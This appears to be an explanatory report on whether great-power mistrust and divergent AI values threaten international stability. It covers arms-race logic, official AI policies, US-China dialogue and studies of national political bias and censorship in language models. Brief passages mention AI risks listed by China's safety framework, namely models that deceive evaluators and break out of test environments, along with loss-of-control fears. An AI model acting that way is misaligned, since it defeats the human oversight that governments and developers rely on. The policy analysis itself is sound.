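# Great-power mistrust, divergent AI values and international stability

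## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI). American and Chinese companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and governments in Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Brussels treat the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The same governments also worry about what the technology may do, and the American and Chinese leaders discussed it at their summits in 2026. Researchers in international relations and AI governance ask whether the rivalry makes the world more dangerous, and one claim recurs in their work.

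According to the claim, the great powers do not trust one another and hold different ideas of what AI is for, how states should govern it and what values it should carry. States have lived with mistrust and differences of values for centuries, but as AI grows more powerful, the two together make the world less stable. Governments rush AI systems into use, assume the worst about each other's moves and miss agreements that would have left all of them better off, which raises the chance of a war or of an accident that nobody can contain.

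The claim has no canonical text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an early version, in which armed forces that assume the worst of each other rush to field systems they have not properly tested. From the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong's *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* argued that major powers lack mutual trust and can hardly verify each other's intentions, so each relies on strength and acts on its fear of being overtaken.

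The claim is a chain of four links:

1. States differ over AI.
2. They distrust one another, in the sense that each believes the other would probably exploit its restraint rather than return it.
3. Difference and distrust together produce racing, misreading or failed coordination.
4. Racing, misreading and failed coordination make conflict or catastrophe more likely.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Official documents may conflict even if the officials behind them fear the same accidents. Distrust may be real and still allow limited deals, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

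The word "together" needs the most care. The United States and the European Union disagree about how to regulate AI, and nobody expects them to fight over it. Two rivals with identical aims can still race if each wants to be first. Anyone who defends the full claim therefore has to show what a difference in values adds to mistrust alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points to one possible answer. It cites an observation by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, that Americans commonly justify the urgency of beating China by assuming that American AI would carry better values. A government that believes this about its own AI will see coming second as a greater loss and take larger risks to come first.

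A race can waste money without hurting anyone, so the claim that racing could lead to catastrophe needs a separate argument. For this, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", which means something that may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a disaster more likely or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that the mere belief that an AI arms race is under way could have a similar effect by hindering coordination, discouraging safety precautions and drawing money into autonomous weapons. They present this as a hypothesis and do not measure any of these effects.

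### Three kinds of difference

Talk of "inconsistent" AI values runs together three things that can vary independently.

Governments may differ in their concepts and aims. CSET observed that the Chinese approach to AI safety covers the reliability and "controllability" of systems, as an American engineer would expect, but also their effect on social stability, which democratic governments do not treat as part of AI safety. Two delegations could therefore sign the same statement on AI safety and understand its promises differently.

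They may also differ in rules and institutions. The European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024 that binds companies in every member state and bans some uses, such as certain schemes that score people by social behaviour. The US Congress has passed no comparable law.

Finally, the systems themselves may behave differently. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those on the American models it used for comparison. This difference may reflect only how much effort each company put into its safeguards, so it does not show a distinctively Chinese value. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it and bypass the safeguards altogether.

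"Value divergence" is best used only for differences between states over what AI is for, which risks matter and whose interests it should serve. It is then an empirical question whether those differences show up in laws or in chatbots' answers.

### Stability

International stability is a condition in which war between major states is unlikely and disputes do not readily escalate. Strategic stability is a narrower term from nuclear strategy. Cai traces its general definition to a 1990 joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States, which defined it as a balance of forces that leaves neither side with a motive to launch a nuclear first strike.

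The concept has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side gains by striking first, even when tension is high. Missiles that an enemy cannot find support crisis stability because they will survive an attack and can be used to retaliate. Better sensors could undermine it. Cai notes that AI that helps locate mobile missile launchers would affect China and Russia more, because both rely on such launchers for deterrence. Arms-race stability holds when neither side gains by rushing to build more weapons. Two states can have crisis stability without arms-race stability if both are safe from a surprise attack but keep adding to their arsenals.

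Chinese and Russian writers often want a wider definition. In June 2016 the two governments complained in a joint statement that the world treats strategic stability as a purely military matter, and Cai's concept of "complex strategic stability" also includes economic strength, technology and diplomatic influence. The wider definition has some merit, since states do quarrel over all of these, but it is awkward for testing the claim. If the balance of technology is part of stability, any large advance in AI disturbs stability by definition, whereas the narrow definition leaves open whether it does.

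### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. State A, worried about its border, buys artillery. State B cannot see into the minds of A's leaders, notices only the guns, and buys some too. A now has better grounds for worry than it had at the start. Neither government wanted anything but safety, and both end up poorer and more frightened. (Game theorists model the choice that A and B face in more than one way, and the models lead to different advice.)

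In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that two conditions make the dilemma more severe. The first is that offence has the advantage over defence, so a state that waits to be attacked will probably lose. The second is that offensive and defensive means look alike, so a peaceful state cannot show that it is peaceful by what it buys. Jervis called a world where both conditions hold "doubly dangerous", because even a state content with what it has must behave like an aggressor. When neither holds, a state can fortify its border without alarming others. False beliefs about these conditions can do as much harm as the conditions themselves. Before 1914, European general staffs expected attack to win quickly, but the war became a stalemate in the trenches.

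Some realists dispute this scheme, arguing that attackers and defenders can use most weapons equally well, so the offence-defence balance explains little.

That objection has some force for tanks, and it comes close to describing the problem with AI software, because offensive and defensive software are unusually hard to tell apart. A coastal fort cannot invade anyone, and a satellite photograph will show that it is a fort. Inspecting a model that finds flaws in computer code does not show whether its owner will repair those flaws or use them to break into other people's systems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes writing an exploit as "just coding aimed at someone else's systems". Cai lists defensive and offensive uses under a single heading, which ranges from automatic software repair to a "hacker robot" that can attack and defend.

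Two further features of AI make matters worse. First, a general-purpose model that drafts contracts can also help plan military logistics, and the data centre running it looks the same from outside in both cases. Second, the owner can switch it from one use to the other in an afternoon, without retooling a factory. An inspector with full access to such a system might learn a good deal about what it could do but very little about what its owner meant to do with it. Specialists still disagree on the separate question of whether AI also gives attackers the advantage.

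### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

Fear alone does not explain war. Fighting takes lives and money, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the territory's value, both states prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Such a division exists as long as war costs something.

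Private information can hide a settlement that both states would prefer to war. Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Suppose B wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 70%. It expects 60 from a war, while A will not let it have more than 50 in peace, so B fights. A could tell B the truth, but B knows that A would claim to be strong either way. Proof might settle the matter, but giving it can sacrifice the advantage it reveals, much as a poker player who shows a strong hand loses what the hand would have won. AI development creates plenty of private information. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk, so a foreign government that judges American strength by the models on sale is probably relying on outdated information.

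The commitment problem is a state's inability to bind itself now not to use greater power later, and it can arise even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning a war is 60% today and will be 90% next year. Next year A will expect 80 from war and accept nothing less in a settlement, leaving B at most 20. B can expect 30 from war today. A would gladly promise to keep leaving B a larger share, but no court above states can enforce the promise, so B has a reason to attack while it still can. German generals in 1914 reasoned partly along these lines about Russia, whose rearmament programme was due for completion in 1917. Russia could make no promise about its conduct after 1917 that Berlin had to believe.

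If a lead in AI brought lasting military superiority, the leading state would face the same disbelief, and its rival would have the same motive for preventive action. Preventive action means sabotage or attack to stop another state from becoming stronger later.

### The great powers in AI, and the gap between them

Two great powers are at the frontier of AI, the United States and China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Russia's AI industry lags well behind, but Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal and is ready to automate parts of it. CSET cites its plan for Poseidon, an underwater drone that would carry nuclear warheads and steer itself. The European Union matters mainly for the rules it writes.

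Measured in time, the Chinese AI frontier is a little over half a year behind the American one, though other measures give a different picture of the gap. On the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. US government testing gives similar figures. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, and in CAISI's summer tests GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched an American model from December 2025. These figures probably understate the American lead somewhat, because they count from public release. ChinaTalk adds two months for models that American companies have built but not yet released, though that is the author's personal estimate.

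The gap in test scores between the best American and Chinese models can look small or large, depending on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October on a Bloomberg Intelligence note that put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a wider gap on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one. Such scores depend on how hard the questions are, because all the good models score near the top on an easy test. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology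 gap with US* (2026).

The lag in months is the steadier guide, but governments do not act on it alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian argues that much of that impression comes from China's electricity supply, engineers and data, which are weak evidence of how good its models are.

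## How do the great powers' ideas and values for AI differ?

Governments' own texts are the natural place to check whether states really differ over AI. The most important American text is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. China's texts for foreigners are the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, and an Action Plan from July 2025. Its rules for its own companies include 2023 measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The European Union has the AI Act, and Russia has a national AI strategy that it adopted in 2019 and later revised.

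These texts do different jobs. The AI Act is a law with fines, the American plan is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, and Xi's Initiative is an appeal to other countries that binds nobody. Anyone who sets China's diplomacy beside America's industrial strategy will find China the gentler of the two, and published comparisons sometimes do just that. With that caution, the four positions look roughly like this:

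| | United States | China | European Union | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI is for** | Technological dominance, growth, military strength | Growth through use across the whole economy; development in poorer countries | A single market in AI that people can trust | Catching up, independence from foreign technology, defence |
| **Which risks count** | Losing the lead to China; cyberattacks and biological weapons; heavy regulation | Threats to the political order; foreign restrictions on technology; lately also loss of control | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights; "systemic risks" from the largest models | Dependence on others; rules that slow development |
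| **Who should govern it** | National governments, with light rules; no global regulator | The state at home, the United Nations abroad | EU institutions and national regulators, through binding law | The state, with partners that share its values |
| **What values it must respect** | Free speech and "objectivity" | "Core socialist values" at home; equality and sovereignty of states abroad | Human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, non-discrimination | Traditional culture; safety and human rights in general terms |

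### What the four governments want

The American plan treats AI as a contest to be won. In its opening pages, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. To that end, it recommends that agencies remove rules that slow companies down, help them build data centres faster, sell allies American chips and models as a package, and resist Chinese influence in the bodies that set technical standards. The plan also addresses risks by having federal experts test whether frontier models could help hackers and makers of biological weapons.

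Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in September Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that rushing regulation into law would lose the race to China.

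Chinese diplomats begin with development when they discuss AI. In *Conflicting views*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, the Russian scholars Igor Khodachek and Yana Leksyutina (2026) compare the American and Chinese texts. They write that China presents AI as a global public good, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and promises poorer countries infrastructure and training. They contrast this with the Genesis Mission, an American programme that combines the data of national laboratories with private computing power and restricts the most advanced capabilities to trusted partners. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), a Chinese account, also emphasises development, arguing that for many developing countries, uses in health care, schools and farming are more immediate than debates over frontier models. Xiao adds that governance should not become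 an instrument of "technological containment", a remark plainly aimed at American limits on chip exports.

Within China, however, Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires anyone who provides such a service to the public to uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012 and that includes prosperity, patriotism and harmony. The same article forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity. The minister of state security also included a threat to the political regime among six principal AI risks in a September 2026 essay, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

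The US government also has views on what a chatbot may say. The Action Plan recommended that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". An American company that refuses loses the government as a customer but can still offer its model to the public, which a Chinese company that refuses its own government's demands cannot lawfully do.

European lawmakers focused first on harm to individuals. Besides its bans, the AI Act sets strict duties for systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The lawmakers were also concerned about harm by governments, so the Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Europe's worry that governments could misuse AI and China's worry that AI could threaten the government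 reflect a real disagreement about whose interests the rules should serve. The Act is the most detailed statement of AI values that any great power has made, but it does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, which are the most likely to matter in a war.

Russia's government puts speed first. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025) quotes the national strategy, under which the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development". Putin rejected calls for a moratorium in 2023 and said he wanted Russia to be among the most favourable places in the world to develop AI. He also said that traditional culture should regulate technological progress, and gave Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov as examples of its ideals. This seems to give engineers little practical guidance. Pomozova and Litvak,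 who both teach in Moscow, describe Russia's ethical regulation as "unimpressive so far" and mostly reactive. But they still see an opportunity for Russia in this area, because a country that lags in chips and researchers can gather like-minded states around a code of ethics.

If governments compete by publishing their values for AI, those texts are partly advertising. Pomozova and Litvak observe that nearly identical wording on safety, transparency and human rights often hides different goals. They are less careful when they contrast American, European and Russian ambitions for superiority with China's concern for "the common well-being of all mankind". That phrase comes from a paper the Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote for other countries, and in 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

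National values can also change with an election. In an article published in spring 2025, Pomozova and Litvak described American documents as insisting, like European ones, on inclusivity and gender balance. A few months later, the Action Plan recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal guidelines on AI risk. Washington thus moved away from Brussels on this point within a year, without any effect on fears of war.

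### One race or several

The best-known difference is over the goal. Many people in Washington believe there is a single race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They expect the first AGI to help build a better successor, which will build a better one still, so that whoever is slightly ahead at that point will pull away from everyone else. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that this "winner-takes-all" logic was the reason almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) likewise found that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many American policy discussions.

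Chinese policy centres more on spreading the use of AI across the economy and government. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the same think tank as Mehta, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races", including in manufacturing, humanoid robots and connected devices. The State Council's "AI+" programme supports his view. According to Khodachek and Leksyutina, it covers six fields, from science and industry to public administration, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach about 70% penetration in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Such targets reward ministries for getting hospitals and factories to use AI, but do not help a laboratory that wants to build the first superhuman system.

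Several Americans doubt that China's stated focus on AI applications fully reflects its priorities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described one form of this doubt to the Los Angeles Times without endorsing it. He said people in the American AI world are so sure AGI will transform everything that they cannot believe China is not pursuing it too, and they wonder whether the talk of applications is cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that its leaders have made a virtue of the shortage. The heads of Chinese laboratories complain openly about it. Remler also said that Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Their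 reaction suggests that they do care about frontier AI.

Chinese executives do talk about AGI. In their work on AI doctrines, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. Xiao notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), an article on the coming US-China talks, that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both spoken about it in public. But the Chinese state has not paid for a race on the American scale. Sheehan pointed out that OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion in the spring of 2026, while leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each.

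Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, largely accepted the Chinese position as stated. He judged that the Chinese were less convinced of AGI's importance than the Americans, and so found warnings about runaway systems abstract. Sullivan and Remler may both be right, since a government can believe in applications and also lack the resources for anything else. The "AI+" targets and the modest funding are good evidence of what China is doing now, but not of what it would do with unlimited chips. No document could settle that question, because a state that is behind has good reason to deny that it is racing.

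The American and Chinese approaches differ greatly in emphasis, but the contrast is less sharp than in the slogans. The American Action Plan also includes measures to spread AI through industry and government, and Chinese laboratories keep releasing models that compete for places near the top of the rankings.

### Safety, security and "SI"

Some of the disagreement is about words. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", or preventing accidents, and "security", or protection against enemies. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a change of priorities, but the most natural Chinese translation of both names is the same. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be referring to unintended model behaviour, foreign hacking or rumours that unsettle the public.

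German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost* also mean both "safety" and "security", and a competent interpreter can handle the ambiguity. It does harm when it hides a difference in substance, such as the Chinese habit of counting social stability as part of AI safety.

The summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026 added a second problem of vocabulary. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which the American side named the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", while Beijing said that it respected the American choice and that the two countries should keep discussing it. Days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental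 dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 29 September Trump signed an order that requires the US government to say "superintelligence", or SI, and to stop recognising the term "artificial intelligence". *中美AI “拐点”* (陈, 2026), an article from Chinese state television, quoted his explanation that "artificial" means fake and the technology is real.

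American official usage now applies the word "superintelligence" to everything from chatbots to image generators, although researchers had already defined it as AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. For example, *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models of every size, an "SI platform". The broader usage matters little for most purposes, but it could complicate an agreement between the two governments to forbid superintelligence in the original sense. The American draft would need a new word for it, or it would appear to forbid the entire AI industry.

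Liu Chong, a Chinese researcher, has proposed that the two countries sort out their terms first. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to the Ministry of State Security. In an article of 28 September 2026, which Báo Mới summarised, Liu argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe systems. He would have the two countries track how risks change and agree on a level of response for each stage. For that they need common answers to some awkward questions:

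- How much autonomy in a model is dangerous?
- When does a model's behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training?

Neither country would have to share its models or adopt the other's policies. Liu wants a minimum of cooperation that could survive fierce competition.

Unofficial Chinese and American groups have begun comparing definitions of AI terms. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, experts convened by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026 each side had published three reports on terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). An official precedent is the joint glossary of nuclear terms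 that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2015, after several years of work led by China. Many arms-control specialists thought it achieved little for the effort involved.

Liu proposes more than a glossary, because his definitions would have consequences. If both governments agree that a certain degree of autonomy is dangerous, they have agreed on something close to a red line, even if they call it a level of response. They would have to agree on that threshold knowing that American companies would probably reach it first. Liu also wants American companies to disclose more about their closed models, which would place little burden on Chinese developers of open-weight models. The proposal can still be sincere, but the two governments would have to negotiate over the definitions. Another CICIR researcher, Li Yan, discusses limits more directly. In *從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線*, Li allows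 for multilateral rules that would cap competition or set red lines.

### Different forecasts

Behind much of this lies a disagreement about facts. A government that expects AI to be like electricity and one that expects it to be like the atomic bomb will write different policies even if they care about exactly the same things. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the published views of experts by what they expect AI to become:

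- **The dominance doctrine.** AI will soon automate AI research, so a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader will use its systems to design weapons and defences that make rivals' forces useless, perhaps including their nuclear forces. The builders will stay in control throughout.
- **The extinction doctrine.** AI will become as powerful as the dominance doctrine predicts, and about as soon, but nobody will know how to control it. Humanity dies out or permanently loses power, whichever country built the system.
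- **The replacement doctrine.** AI will take over many human tasks and may make countries much richer or put millions out of work, but it will not let one state subdue all the others or end civilisation.

The doctrines disagree about whether AI will soon far exceed human abilities and, if so, whether its makers will be able to control it, which are questions of prediction rather than values.

Three governments could all want only a safe, prosperous and independent country, yet act differently because they hold different doctrines about AI. The first believes in dominance, so it races because it thinks coming second means subordination. The second believes in extinction and wants everyone to stop, including itself. The third believes in replacement, so it invests in AI as it would in any important industry and considers the other two hysterical. It sees no need for a treaty like those governing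 nuclear weapons, and it may not notice how frightened the first government is. Amadori and colleagues conclude that such a mixture creates a "volatile environment". They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

The taxonomy describes experts. Amadori and colleagues extend it to states only in their conclusion, and they do not classify any government's policy. They also have a stake in the answer, since they work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company, and they end by calling for urgent international coordination. Governments fit the scheme loosely at best. Trump's remarks in September come close to the dominance doctrine, since he expects a winner and rejects the warnings of doom. China's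 "AI+" programme and most of the AI Act resemble the replacement doctrine. Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world fits the dominance doctrine, but Russia's strategy is mostly about catching up.

Some differences that people attribute to values may come from different forecasts about AI. If so, those differences should change with new evidence, whereas values should mostly stay the same. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Two years later, a Chinese standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive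 their evaluators and break out of test environments. In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control". The Trump administration, which Sullivan had found uninterested in the subject, began exploring talks with China after Mythos appeared. Chinese officials' expectations of AI apparently changed between 2024 and 2026, although the Communist Party's values did not and its rules on socialist values stayed in force.

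The evidence is only suggestive, because the framework is non-binding guidance for companies and officials may adopt fashionable vocabulary for diplomatic reasons. Still, the pattern is encouraging for those who hope for agreements. A demonstration can change a forecast, even though it will not persuade Beijing that its political system is not worth protecting.

### Human control

The powers' official positions are most alike on the principle that people must stay in control of AI. Xi's 2023 Initiative asked developers to keep AI under human control, and Xi repeated the point in July 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic were warning about. The AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, and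 the code of practice for the largest models lists loss of control as a systemic risk. The American Action Plan emphasized dominance but also recommended research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. Pomozova and Litvak found human oversight in the principles of all four powers, including Russia. Human oversight is also on the agenda of the US-China talks, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, and in 2024 the two countries affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

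The great powers agree less about which humans should control AI and how. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. The Chinese government takes human control to include state control over what AI systems tell the public.

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but only at companies that offer a service to the public. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house might therefore escape inspection. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with access to models during training. Zhao noted that neither American nor Chinese law gives outsiders a right to that access.

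## Do AI systems from different countries carry different values?

Official documents show what governments want from AI, but not how AI systems answer political questions. Researchers can find that out by asking many models the same questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Here, a model "carries values" if its answers lean consistently in one direction, whether or not it has anything like beliefs.

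A chatbot's national leaning matters for stability if people in power rely on its answers. An American and a Chinese diplomat who each ask a chatbot from their own country about the South China Sea might get incompatible accounts that both look neutral.

### An early comparison

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a fresh conversation, they showed the model its own description of a figure and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They chose this method over asking the models for their opinions because answers to political questionnaires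 change when the wording changes slightly.

The sharpest contrast was between American models working in English and Chinese models working in Chinese. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists scored much higher with the American models, while Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders scored higher with the Chinese ones. Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with progressive causes more favorably than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model seemed more international in outlook than the one from Baidu, which serves mainly the Chinese market.

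The paper's title goes beyond what the experiment could establish. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify what caused the differences, and a developer's ideology is only one possible cause.

### How an outlook gets into a model

A national outlook can enter a chatbot at any of three stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model text, mostly from the web, to produce a "base model" that can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, people or other models rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. Once the service is running, many companies also use filters to block certain questions or replies.

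Government-written text can get into pretraining data without the developer intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese Communist Party had scripted for newspapers or that appeared on an official study app. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, some 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

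To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model described it as a democracy. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles the training of a commercial model. But when the researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them word for word, so their training data probably included the text.

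State media can make up a much larger share of the available training text in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles, found that such articles made up 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

The language of the question also matters, because a model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and showed them unlabelled to nine research assistants. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version friendlier to Beijing 75.3% of the time. For other questions they split about evenly. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, where the press was less free, American models were also more favourable to the government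 in the local language than in English. This last result is a correlation, but together the experiments make a good case that Beijing already has some influence over American chatbots, probably without having tried to gain it.

Post-training can push a model in a direction particular to its developer. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models from American, French and Chinese laboratories. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it strayed over the border, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Each country took both roles. The score was log P(China) − log P(other country), where P is the probability the model gave to each answer. Zero means the model had no preference, and each extra point multiplies the odds of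 it choosing China by about 2.7.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models (all but 01.AI's Yi) moved towards it. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China.

Bladon and Bent go further than their evidence supports when they conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than pretraining. They studied only seven laboratories, and the six-to-one split in the direction of the shift could easily be chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives a firmer result (p = 0.032). They also concede that a base model may have leanings that multiple-choice questions do not reveal. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers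 by changing only the text it was trained on. The most likely explanation of both results is that pretraining supplies a range of possible answers and post-training makes some of them much more probable. Comparing models before and after post-training cannot show whether the raters' opinions, the company's instructions or something else caused the change.

Chinese companies have a legal reason to intervene, since the 2023 measures set content rules and require a security assessment before any public launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the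 time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

Some answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

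Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved the law caused this, but two of their checks make it the best explanation. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would not happen if the Chinese models were simply weaker. And ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version from before the measures took effect, though its academic origins may also have contributed to its fewer refusals.

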